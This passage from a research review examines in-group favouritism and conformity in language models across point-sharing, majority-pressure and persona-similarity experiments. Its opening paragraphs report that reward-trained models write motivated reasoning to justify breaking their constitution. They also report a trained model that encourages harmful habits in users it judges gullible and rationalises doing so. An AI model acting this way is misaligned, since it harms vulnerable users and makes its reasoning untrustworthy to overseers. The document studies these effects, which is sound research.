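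The pairs of opposite settings provide the most convincing evidence. The two models that advised on gambles started from the same weights and learned from the same kind of choices, yet after training each one argued for the option that had earned it points. This fits the functional definition of motivated reasoning. Neither model had been told that it belonged to a group, so the behaviour does not require group membership.

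There are several reasons for caution. In the four advice settings, the prompt asked the model what it thought the correct response was before it worked through the constitution, which encourages rationalisation. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the constitution, the models obeyed more often, but in most settings their obedience still declined with training, though less smoothly. Gemini, the judge, could see the constitution, so it may have rated reasoning as motivated partly because the reasoning ended in a violation. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on a single model, and rewarded the unwanted behaviour in every training example. They acknowledge that no leading developer is likely to train a model that way.

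A deeper objection is that the written reasoning may not have influenced the answer, and that the model may have only learned to produce plausible text to go with it. Howe and Carroll reply that whether a chain of thought is motivated is a separate question from whether it is accurate, since reasoning can be slanted towards a conclusion and still accurately record how the model got there. This is true, but their ratings cover only the text, so they show that it is slanted but not whether the slant determined the answer.

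### Why a training effect is not a context effect

In nearly all these comparisons, the researchers varied a model's training and not its context, so even a large effect does not measure how much social context affects the model's reasoning.

Comparing "we" with "they" is a partial exception, because the weights are the same for both openings. Training on the Twitter posts widened the gap between the two openings, so in that limited sense it made the models more susceptible to a pronoun. But "We are" does not assign the model to any group, and the score measures the tone of a sentence rather than whether the model accepts a claim. A model could write warmly about "us" and still judge evidence from Blue and Green the same way. Many of Itzhak and colleagues' scores also compare two prompts given to one model, but their in-group scores varied too much between runs to estimate the size of the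 effect reliably.

In real conversations, both training and context affect what a model writes. Hu and colleagues also scored sentences from two public collections of chats between people and models. The models scored 1.80 for solidarity and 1.57 for hostility, while the users scored 1.86 and 2.58. A model's reply continues text that includes the user's messages, so a hostile sentence about "them" may come from the model's training or from following the user's lead. Hu and colleagues recognise this possibility, but records of past chats cannot distinguish the two explanations because they don't show how the same model would have replied to a less hostile user.

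Williams and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, but with individual users rather than groups. They gave one trained model the same user twice, changing only the description of the user's character. When the description suggested someone gullible or dependent, the model encouraged a harmful habit and wrote reasoning to justify it. When it suggested someone independent, the model gave appropriate advice. Training had made the model sensitive to this cue even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable. But the weights were identical in both cases, so the difference between the two replies came from the description. To measure the effect of belonging to a group, researchers have to repeat the comparison with a group label.

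## Does an arbitrary group label make a model favour its group?

Tajfel's point-sharing task is a simple way to test how a group label changes a fixed model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues ran a version of it with 64 agents, all copies of GPT-4o mini. An agent here is a model that a program prompts repeatedly, keeping a record for it between turns. Each agent played a pupil at the same school, and the researchers randomly split them into two equal groups.

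In each trial, an agent chose one column from a grid with two rows and 13 columns. The two numbers in that column were the points two other pupils would get. Low-numbered columns favoured the pupil in the top row, high-numbered columns favoured the pupil in the bottom row, and column 7 treated them equally. The agent got no points from its own choice and knew the two pupils only by number and group.

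The researchers used three grids, which differed in how many points one pupil lost when the other gained. In the equal-penalty grid, column 7 gave each pupil 12 points and column 4 gave them 15 and 9, so one pupil gained as much as the other lost. In the double-penalty grid, when one pupil gained two points, the other typically lost four. In the half-penalty grid, when one pupil gained four points, the other typically lost two. The table shows the average column that agents chose. Where the two pupils came from different groups, the pupil from the agent's own group had the top row.

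| Grid | Both pupils from own group | Both from other group | One from each | One from each, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 6.78 | 6.72 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 6.84 | 6.88 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 6.78 | 6.47 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents stayed close to the middle when both pupils came from the same group, and moved clearly towards their own side when the pupils came from different groups. A general bias towards low numbers cannot explain this, because it would have affected every column. When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the equal-penalty grid, the agents' choices also moved to the other end.

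Favouritism was strongest in the half-penalty grid, where it required the least sacrifice. But the middle column of that grid takes two points from each pupil, while either end gives the pair five points in total. An agent that wanted to hand out as many points as possible would choose one of the ends, and the label might only determine which one.

The last column of the table shows a version in which all 64 agents formed one group and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. The favouritism vanished, which shows that it is not automatic. Wang and colleagues think that the model has learned a norm of treating people fairly, which overrides its bias when it believes that people are involved. That is plausible, but "human" is not an arbitrary label, and the experiment did not compare humans with another meaningful out-group, such as pupils from another school.

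The experiment also doesn't isolate the label's effect. The prompt told agents that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points, which might suggest that they should favour their own group. The agents also wrote reflections after each trial that stayed in their memory, and they increasingly favoured their own group over the trials. The averages therefore combine the effect of the label with the effect of these reflections.

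### Single choices and refusals

In a one-shot design, the model makes a single choice with no earlier interactions to remember, so memory of them cannot affect the result. Lee's *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026) used this design, assigning models to arbitrary groups before a single allocation. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee's study as a reproduction of the minimal-group effect.

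Other one-shot results are less clear, partly because some models refuse the task. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave a minimal-group allocation to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Without a persona, the model refused in 10 to 24% of trials, depending on the version. Refusals fell below 5% when the prompt included one sentence describing an agreeable or sceptical personality. Bose nearly missed this because the software that sorted the responses did not recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies and classified them as unreadable.

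Telling the model that it was taking part in a study of group bias also changed the refusal rate, but not always in the same direction. Refusals rose from 14.4% to 23.8% with the textbook groups, supposedly based on a preference for Klee or Kandinsky. They fell from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups had nonsense names and a coin toss determined membership.

When the model knew about the study and did answer, it favoured its own group's member by 13 to 25% of the points, whether it had no persona or the agreeable one. Bose's benchmark for people is about 35%. The model's averages exclude the trials in which it refused, and nobody knows how it would have divided the points in those.

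### When giving has a cost

Chen identified a different weakness in the published minimal-group studies of language models. In every one that Chen could find, the model lost nothing by giving points away, so it might have favoured its group simply because the prompt seemed to call for it. Chen tests this in a preprint, then examines how much of the favouritism comes from the label and how much from what agents have seen their groups do. The study covers 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, with about 4,400 small societies and 3.3 million calls to the models.

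A typical society has eight agents, all running the same model, in two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other, and the program records who gave what to whom in the logs of the agents involved. Each agent's log, which Chen calls its history, ends up with about 30 events.

Each agent then makes a series of separate choices, with no memory of the previous ones. These come in matched pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the prompt includes the history or shows the group labels. In the free version of the task, the prompt tells the agent that it receives nothing either way. In the costly version, the agent may keep some or all of the ten points for itself. Chen measures three quantities, all in points out of ten:

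- Favouritism = points given to the in-group candidate − points given to the out-group candidate
- Cue effect = favouritism with labels and no history − favouritism with neither
- History effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels and no history

For GPT-4.1 mini in the free version, the cue effect was 6.23. If the model divides the points evenly without labels, this is a split of roughly 8 to 2. Ten rounds of history added only 0.42, with a 95% interval that includes zero. In the costly version, the cue effect was 1.84 and the history effect was 3.77.

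The two effects add up to 6.65 points in the free version and 5.61 in the costly one. Testing only agents with both a label and a history would show similar favouritism in the two versions, but would not reveal that most of it came from the label in one and from the history in the other.

To find out what made the free version so sensitive to labels, Chen changed its prompt one phrase at a time. With the original prompt, 54% to 58% of choices gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the words "you receive nothing either way", which have nothing to do with groups, reduced this to 25%. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero. Part of the large effect of a bare label therefore seems to come from how the free task presents the choice.

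The table gives the results for ten of the 18 models.

| Model | Cue effect, free | Cue effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
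| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When giving had a cost, the cue effect shrank by 2 to 7 points in all 12 OpenAI models where it had exceeded 3 points in the free version. It shrank by less than 1 point in Claude Haiku 4.5. The history effect reached about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the OpenAI models in the costly version. It often looks small in the free version because of a ceiling effect. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, already gives its own group nearly everything based on the label alone, so history can add almost nothing. o3 gave its group less based on the label, and history added 5.29 points even when giving was free.

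The costly version has its own measurement problem, because a history also makes agents more generous. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history, but most models kept less than 3 with one. An agent that shares more points will show a bigger gap between the candidates even if its preference has not changed. For example, an agent that always gives its own group two thirds of what it shares will favour that group by 2 points when it shares 6, and by 3 when it shares 9. Some of the fall in the cue effect, and some of the rise in the history effect, must come from this. Comparing the proportion of the shared points that each candidate receives would avoid the problem.

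Generosity probably doesn't fully explain the favouritism, because it grew with the length of the history. Chen varied the number of rounds from 0 to 20. GPT-5.6 Terra's history effect was 7.4 points after two rounds, while GPT-4.1 and o3 were still becoming more partial after ten or more. GPT-4o mini divided its points about evenly however many rounds it had played, although its bias grew over time in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. This may be because Wang's agents reread their own reflections, whereas Chen's read a log of allocations.

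### Recognising individuals under hidden labels

Agents continue to favour their own group when the group labels are hidden after a few rounds. Earlier work took this as a sign of a lasting group bias. But if an agent's log records that A7 was on the Blue team, the agent can still tell which team A7 belongs to after the label next to A7's name is hidden.

Chen therefore gave the two candidates new random names but left the log unchanged, so the agent could no longer look them up in the log. With labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 points to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. With labels visible, the new names made no difference on 11 of the 15 models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points on the others.

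The favouritism that remains when labels are hidden therefore comes mostly from agents recognising particular peers. But agents with a history also favoured strangers they could not recognise, if those strangers carried their group's label. On GPT-4.1 mini, the label alone gave a stranger from the agent's group a lead over one from the other group, and having a history increased that lead by 3.49 points. Neither stranger had given the agent anything, so the agent could not have been repaying them personally.

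### Scripted histories

Live play cannot show which feature of a history causes the favouritism, because each model creates its own. Chen replaced the live rounds with six invented logs:

- In the polarised history, each group favours its own members.
- In the egalitarian history, everyone divides the points five and five.
- In the counter-norm history, the agent's own group favours the other group.
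- In the history with a conflicting individual record, groups favour themselves, but the in-group candidate has always been mean to the agent (0 to 2 points) and the out-group candidate generous (8 to 10).
- Two further logs take the polarised history apart. One contains only the agent's own past choices, and the other only everyone else's.

Agents then made a costly choice between two familiar peers with the labels hidden. The table shows how many more points the in-group peer received.

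| Model | Polarised | Counter-norm | Egalitarian | Own choices only | Others' choices only | Conflicting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | −5.04 | 1.15 | 5.07 | 4.21 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −6.44 | 0.76 | 5.36 | 5.84 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −9.01 | 0.24 | 6.33 | 8.43 | −8.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −5.44 | 0.85 | 5.23 | 6.52 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | −6.72 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 4.96 | −7.51 |
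| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | −5.91 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 3.63 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −3.23 | 0.00 | −0.28 | 0.65 | −4.02 |

Greater generosity could widen a gap between the candidates but not reverse it. The counter-norm history reversed the favouritism of the three Claude models and the 15 OpenAI models. After the egalitarian history, no model favoured its own group by more than 1.6 points.

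A built-in preference for the model's own group can explain little of these results. If only the history mattered, the polarised and counter-norm results would be equal and opposite, so their average would be zero. The average is about 0.5 points in favour of the model's own group for GPT-4.1 mini and almost exactly zero for GPT-5.6 Terra. For all 15 OpenAI models, it is within 0.7 points of zero.

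Larger models seem more likely to go by a peer's own record when it conflicts with the group pattern. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest kept favouring the mean insider. Showing the labels moved some models back towards favouring their group. GPT-4.1 went from preferring the outsider by 1.6 points to preferring the insider by 0.5.

### Models that divide the points evenly

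GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 look impartial in live play. Astra divided the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. But with scripted histories, the three models respond very differently to the same evidence, so they may behave alike in live play for different reasons.

Since Astra sided with whichever group the history favoured, Chen argues that its impartiality in live play was self-fulfilling. Every agent in a society was a copy of Astra and began with an even split, so the agents saw only even splits from then on. Astra was also influenced more by others' choices than by its own. It showed almost no favouritism after reading only its own biased choices, but favoured its group by almost 5 points after reading everyone else's.

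Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way, but Claude Opus 5.5 shifted mainly in one direction. When it read that its group favoured the other side, it did too, by 3.23 points, but reading that each group favoured itself moved it by only 0.83 points. Its developer may have trained it, deliberately or not, to avoid favouring its own side. Chen calls this a "built-in reluctance". Susceptibility can therefore depend on the direction of the influence as well as on the model.

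All three models would have scored zero for group favouritism on a test that used only bare labels. That score would have poorly predicted how Astra and Sonnet would act among agents that already take sides, for example in a society that includes models that favour their own group more strongly.

### Do the agents have any loyalty?

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in groups and have no fixed loyalty to their own group. The counter-norm results strongly support the second claim, at least in the point-sharing task. Agents without a history still modestly favour their own label, by about 2 points in the costly version on a typical OpenAI model, but what they observe can easily outweigh this preference.

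It is less clear whether the rest should be called "conformity". An agent that simply treated others as they had treated it would look like a conformist in both the polarised and the counter-norm histories. In the polarised history, its fellow members have been generous to it and the other group's members have not. In the counter-norm history, its fellow members have given it little. Many of the models do reciprocate, since 11 of them preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider even though the groups as a whole favoured their own members.

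GPT-4.1 mini favoured its group by 5.07 points after reading the log of the agent's own choices. That log doesn't record what anyone gave to the agent or how the rest of the group behaved, so the model could not have been repaying anyone or conforming to the group. It may have treated its own record as a sign of what was normal, as Chen suggests, or just continued the pattern in the log. Conformity to others describes Astra better, because the agent's own choices had almost no effect on it.

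Chen also used the theory to predict what would happen in new situations. In one, two members of the agent's group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. If agents follow their group's norms, a public reprimand from the rest of the group should repair the damage better than an apology from the culprits. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the group was later 2.3 points if nothing further happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the culprits returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, a reprimand also did the most to restore agents' stated identification with their group.

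Another prediction failed on all except the two smallest models. An agent that saw a fellow member win a prize and share it with the group was expected to become more generous to the group as a whole. Chen's explanation, which is reasonable but came after the result, is that one act changes an individual's reputation, while a norm takes repeated behaviour to establish.

The strongest evidence for loyalty comes from an experiment with three groups of unequal wealth, in which Chen offered agents a free move to another group. Agents running eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted, and those running six others accepted at most 10% of the time. Poor agents turned down the chance to join a rich group, usually explaining that their fellow members had supported them. An attachment that grows out of good treatment and survives a better offer is much of what people mean by loyalty, even if it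 isn't fixed.

This favouritism was also easy to redirect. When Chen continued the log as if the agent had joined another group, the agent favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one on 14 of the 15 models. GPT-5.6 Terra agents favoured the new group by 9.8 points, although they mostly still said they preferred the old one. Asking them only which group they belonged to would therefore have wrongly predicted how they would share their points.

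### How much depends on the wording

Chen repeated the main tests with four wordings of the prompt, and the results varied considerably. In the free version, the cue effect changed by 3 to 5 points from one wording to another. Replacing "group" with "team" alone raised GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra to the maximum.

In the costly version, the cue effect was steadier but the history effect was not, varying by more than 2 points on eight of the 15 OpenAI models. When Chen rewrote the prompt as plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10, so the clearest example of a shift from label to history depends on the prompt's layout. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for nine more capable models, on which the effect stayed above 2 points in every wording.

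Each result also rests on few independent observations. Agents in one society share a history, so Chen rightly counts each society as a single observation. Each combination of model and condition has only four to eight societies, which is enough to detect a gap of 5 points but not to rank models that differ by half a point. The societies also differ only in their random names and the randomness of the model's replies. A narrow interval therefore means that the same model would probably do the same thing again with the same prompt, but it is not evidence about other prompts. Chen reran only six of the tests on the Claude models, so most of the evidence about new situations comes from one developer's models.

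Sharing points also has no correct answer, so an agent can follow its group's example when it divides ten points without making a mistake or ignoring evidence. But if the group endorses a false claim, an agent that can tell it is false has a reason not to go along. Soffer and colleagues created that conflict by having peers labelled Blue or Green give wrong answers to questions that the model had already answered alone.

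## Does group membership change what a model accepts as true?

Soffer and colleagues took only the multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly alone and asked them again in a new conversation, with a prompt showing that seven peers had all chosen the same wrong option. The peers gave no arguments, and the model had no record of its first answer. The researchers also removed the usual randomness from the model's word choice, so any change in its answer had to come from the change in the prompt.

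They defined the conformity rate as the share of these questions on which a model switched to its peers' wrong option. Switching to a different wrong option did not count. The 12 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included logic puzzles, school and university exam questions, and a version of Asch's line test drawn with rows of equals signs.

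The researchers used three kinds of group. In the first, the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and labelled each peer Blue or Green. In the second, it described the model as an AI assistant and labelled the peers as AI assistants or humans. In the third, it named the model's own family and labelled the peers as members of that family or as GPT models. The table shows the average conformity rate across all models and tasks.

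| Grouping | No groups mentioned | In-group majority | Out-group majority | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
| AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Model families | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| Average of the three | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 9.1 points |

The meaningless colours produced the largest gap. Most of it came from the out-group label, which lowered conformity by 9.1 points (95% interval 4.9 to 13.3). The in-group label raised conformity by 3.1 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.3 to 6.0). These intervals treat the 12 models as independent, although they come from only three families.

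The gap between in-group and out-group conformity is better supported than the division of that gap into in-group trust and out-group distrust. The in-group and out-group prompts differ only in the labels beside the peers' answers, but the neutral prompt also lacks the sentence that assigns the model to a group, and that sentence may have its own effects. Llama-3.2-3B followed the unlabelled majority 40.8% of the time, far more than any other model, and conformed less when the answers carried any group label, including its own group's.

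Associations with particular colours do not explain the result. When Soffer and colleagues moved the models to Group Green, conformity to the in-group went from 14.1% to 14.4%, and conformity to the out-group from 3.4% to 2.9%. (These figures count every trial equally, so they differ slightly from the averages in the table.)

Human majorities were an exception, as models followed them about as often as they followed unlabelled participants (the 1.4-point difference was not statistically significant). Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught models to defer to people, or that models may treat unlabelled participants as human, in which case the label would add no information. Wang and colleagues also found that favouritism disappeared when the other group was human, although their agents were dividing points. Models may also treat "human", unlike a colour, as evidence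 of how likely a peer is to answer correctly.

### A peer who gives the right answer

In a variation, the fourth of the seven peers gave the correct answer and the other six were wrong. Such an ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's participants. Without group labels, the models' average conformity barely changed (13.3% without an ally and 14.1% with one). All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five smaller ones conformed more. Most of the smaller models gave up the wrong answer only when the peers supporting it were nearly outnumbered.

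With group labels, the effect depended on which side the ally came from. The table shows conformity rates for Blue and Green.

| Majority | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Out-group | 4.2% | 2.2% | 5.4% |

Models followed their own group's wrong answer more often when an outsider gave the right answer than when nobody did. Ignoring the outsider would not explain this, because it would leave the model with six wrong answers from its own group instead of seven. The outsider's support may have counted against the correct option, or a single Green label among six Blue ones may have made the groups more prominent in the prompt. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

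A human outsider had the same effect, but a smaller one. Conformity to a wrong AI majority rose from 17.4% to 20.0% when a human participant gave the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues worry about cases where a human reviewer objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved, and another AI then decides which comments to act on. The concern is reasonable, but reviewers normally give reasons, unlike the peers in this experiment.

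### Safety credentials

A real label often indicates reliability as well as membership. To see how the two interact, Soffer and colleagues replaced the colours with safety credentials. In one version the peers were "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems, and in the other they were "safety-audited" or "unaudited" agents. They separately varied whether the model had the credential, lacked it or was told nothing about its own status. The table shows conformity averaged over the two versions.

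| The model's own status | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The model has no group of its own in the middle row, so the 13.4-point effect there comes from the credential alone. That is larger than the gap between Blue and Green. But a safety audit is poor evidence that a system knows the answer to a physics question, and the models' only evidence for the credential was a sentence in the prompt.

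Group membership also has an effect, most clearly in the right-hand column. When the majority lacked the credential, models that also lacked it conformed four times as often as models that had it. But on average, models that lacked the credential followed a majority that had it almost as often as models with no stated status did, so Soffer and colleagues go too far in concluding that credentials leave both in-group favouritism and resistance to the out-group intact. The two wordings gave different results. Telling a model that it was unaligned lowered its conformity to an aligned majority from 19.2% to 14.9%, while telling it that it was unaudited did not significantly change its conformity to an audited majority.

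Here too, an ally could make the model much more likely to conform to the wrong majority. When the model and the majority both had the credential and the correct ally lacked it, conformity averaged 35.8%, the highest in the study.

### Reasoning before the answer

In all these tests, the models had to answer with only a letter. Soffer and colleagues then repeated the colour, AI and model-family tests, but told the models to explain their reasoning first. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell by half, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Averaged over the three groupings, conformity was 8.1% for an in-group majority and 5.6% for an out-group one. Neither figure differs significantly from 6.7%, and the researchers conclude that who holds the wrong view largely stops mattering when models reason first.

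The study's direct comparison of the two groups does not support that conclusion. The gap of 2.4 points between in-group and out-group is statistically significant, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.7. This gap can be significant even when neither group's shift from the neutral prompt is, because the two group prompts are more like each other than like the neutral one, and because the two small shifts go in opposite directions. With colours, the rates were 8.0% and 4.8%. Only the gap between AI and human majorities was too small to distinguish from chance.

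Reasoning therefore removed about three quarters of the average gap. Some of that reduction would be expected because the models conformed less overall. But the group label also mattered less in relative terms. The odds of conforming to the in-group were about 2.4 times the odds of conforming to the out-group without reasoning, and about 1.5 times with it.

The harmful effect of an outsider's correct answer mostly disappeared too. A human who gave the right answer now reduced conformity to a wrong AI majority, from 8.1% to 6.9%. With colours, a small harmful effect remained (8.0% without an ally and 8.6% with an outsider). These results come from ordinary assistant models asked to explain themselves, so they may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

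### An in-group peer against an out-group peer

Soffer and colleagues tested only majorities that were wrong, so resisting the out-group always improved a model's accuracy. The experiment therefore could not show whether models would also reject outsiders who were right. *Truth or Tribe*, a May 2026 preprint, tests this by making two peers disagree.

The researchers gave each agent a one-sentence persona, such as a software engineer who values logical reasoning. A model then wrote six variations of each persona, ranging from "completely unrelated" to "almost same", with target similarity scores from 0 to 1. Peers with scores of 0.6 or more formed the in-group, and those with scores of 0.4 or less formed the out-group. The agent first answered a question alone. It then saw one answer from an in-group peer and one from an out-group peer, in random order and with each peer's persona, and answered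 again.

The two main measures are truth deviation rates, and the third is the difference between them:

- In-group deviation rate (TDR-I) = how often the agent adopts the in-group peer's answer when that answer is wrong
- Out-group deviation rate (TDR-O) = how often the agent adopts the out-group peer's answer when that answer is wrong
- Tribe coefficient = TDR-I − TDR-O

A positive tribe coefficient means the agent adopts wrong answers from similar peers more often than from dissimilar ones. The researchers measured it by having the two peers give different wrong answers. The table shows the coefficient, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions from many subjects. The columns give the difference in similarity between the two peers.

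| Model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −2.7 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 35.5 |

The agent showed little preference when the two peers were about equally similar to it, and a large preference when one was nearly identical to it and the other was unrelated. On other question sets, the preference mostly rose in the same way, though less regularly. With GPT-4o, the preference persisted at every randomness setting the researchers tried.

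An agent given two conflicting answers has to choose between them, so even a weak preference could decide the choice. A further test used a single peer, who gave the same wrong answer whether its persona was similar or dissimilar to the agent's. Each cell shows how often the agent adopted that answer, first from the in-group peer and then from the out-group peer.

| Questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
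|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 28.5% / 22.8% | 41.7% / 38.9% | 74.5% / 71.5% |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 18.7% / 15.5% | 11.9% / 9.2% | 33.2% / 28.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.7% / 56.1% | 69.2% / 59.1% | 91.4% / 89.4% |
| HLE (expert-level exam) | 70.3% / 64.3% | 57.1% / 51.1% | 81.5% / 79.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 38.3% / 30.8% | 34.6% / 29.2% | 75.5% / 72.6% |
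| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30.9% / 23.3% | 21.8% / 18.3% | 81.1% / 77.9% |

The in-group peer had more influence in all 18 comparisons, by 2 to 12 points. That consistency is persuasive, but the difference is small compared with the effect of having any peer. Qwen3-8B accepted most wrong answers on five of the six sets, whoever gave them.

*Truth or Tribe* defines these rates only for questions that the agent had answered correctly alone, but the results do not fit that definition, so the rates should not be read as the share of correct answers that agents abandoned. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B adopted the in-group peer's wrong answer 91.4% of the time, while its error rate rose by only 39.4 points, so it must have been wrong on at least 52% of the questions before it saw any peer. The comparison between peers is still fair, because both gave the same answers to the same questions. The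 in-group peer's advantage shrinks to between 0.4 and 8.1 points when measured by the rise in errors.

The researchers also tested what happens when one of two peers is right. On MMLU-Pro, with the greatest difference in similarity, GPT-4o answered 52.8% of questions correctly when both peers were wrong, 58.0% when only the out-group peer was right, and 87.0% when only the in-group peer was right. DeepSeek-V3 did not benefit from a correct out-group peer, scoring 60.2% compared with 61.5% when both peers were wrong, but it scored 86.1% with a correct in-group peer. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 28.1% to 49.8% with a correct out-group peer and to 86.1% with a correct in-group peer.

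Favouring similar peers led the agents to miss correct information as well as accept errors. At the smallest difference in similarity, GPT-4o relied on both peers almost equally, scoring 71.9% when the out-group peer was right and 72.9% when the in-group peer was right.

### Why similarity is a weaker test than a random label

In the example prompt in *Truth or Tribe*, the agent is a software engineer, the in-group peer is a data scientist and the out-group peer is an artist. The question is what the capital of France is, and the artist answers correctly. But on a question about statistics, preferring the data scientist's answer would be sensible, whatever the agent's own profession. Similar people may share real expertise, so following them can serve an accuracy goal. If the groups were defined by randomly assigned colours, the agent would not have this reason to follow its in-group.

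This problem could partly cancel out over many personas. If the agent is an artist, the similar peer is an artist too, and trusting expertise would mean preferring the out-group peer. The researchers drew their starting personas from a large and varied collection, so both cases probably occurred. But they did not report results by profession or test whether the peers' apparent knowledge was balanced. A better test would keep the two peers fixed and change only the agent's persona from engineer to artist. If the agent's preference reversed, similarity would be the cause.

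Personas can also affect trust for reasons other than similarity. *From Single to Societal* found that agents conformed more to others who shared their persona, which supports the main result in *Truth or Tribe*. It also found that agents treated personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and White people, as less trustworthy. Experimenters therefore have to separate the effect of sharing a persona from the effect of the associations it carries.

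The test with hidden identities does not solve this. When the researchers removed both peers' personas, the tribe coefficient on MMLU-Pro moved towards zero, and they concluded that identity drives the bias. But two anonymous peers in random order are interchangeable, so the coefficient should be zero apart from chance. Hiding the personas also hides any sign of expertise. The test confirms that the agents were responding to the persona text, but it does not show which part of the text mattered.

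Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's tribe coefficient was higher in subjects where its unaided accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.70). The researchers interpret this as the model using a mental shortcut when questions are hard. But a model that rarely errs on easy subjects cannot have a large coefficient there, and relying on someone who seems qualified is reasonable when one does not know the answer.

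In another experiment, GPT-4o judged whether a premise supported a hypothesis, then read one peer's reason for the hypothesis and another's reason against it. The supporting reason moved its judgment more when it came from the in-group peer. This is closer to selective reasoning than copying a peer's answer is, although the same doubt about expertise applies.

### Instructions that reduce the bias

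*Truth or Tribe* tested three ways of reducing the bias, using GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro:

- The identity-blind instruction told the agent to judge answers only on their factual correctness and not to let similarity to a peer influence it.
- Structured counterfactual reasoning made the agent list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before deciding.
- The heterogeneous perspective ensemble made the agent write the views of an imaginary logician and an imaginary sceptic, then combine them with the peers' answers.

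All three interventions lowered the tribe coefficient. The plain instruction worked best, followed by counterfactual reasoning and then the imaginary advisers. This is convenient for developers because the instruction needs only one reply, while the others need three. But the instruction mentions the bias the experiment measures, so the agent may just be following a strong hint. A lower coefficient also does not guarantee more correct answers, since an agent that believed both peers equally often would score zero regardless of its accuracy.

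### Tests with pictures

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) also used arbitrary groups in their preprint *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*. They gave Asch-style tasks to models that can process images. For example, a model saw a reference colour and had to say which of two others matched it. The prompt listed up to ten wrong answers from other participants. They calculated the probability that the model would choose the wrong option, which let them detect shifts too small to change its answer.

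The researchers told each model its nationality, ethnicity or group, and said whether the others shared that identity. In Qwen2.5 32B, the model they examined most closely, conformity was higher when the others shared its identity than when no identities were given, and lower when their identity was different. The results for Blue and Green went in the same direction. Averaged over the three kinds of identity, conformity was up to nearly 60% higher with a shared identity in some models. That figure includes nationality and ethnicity, so it does not measure the effect of an arbitrary label alone.

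In Bellina and colleagues' study, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the peers' answers were correct and almost disappeared when half were. One correct peer in seven made no difference on average to the models Soffer and colleagues tested without group labels. One possible reason for the difference is that Bellina and colleagues measured probabilities, which can shift before the answer does. Their tasks also had only two options, and their models came from a partly different set of families (Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral).

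Like people, the models conformed more when the colours were harder to tell apart. However, confidence in the right answer did not consistently keep a model from conforming. Most of the models also conformed more when the prompt made their responses public rather than private. A model has no reputation to lose in such an experiment, so it may have learned this response to an audience from human writing.

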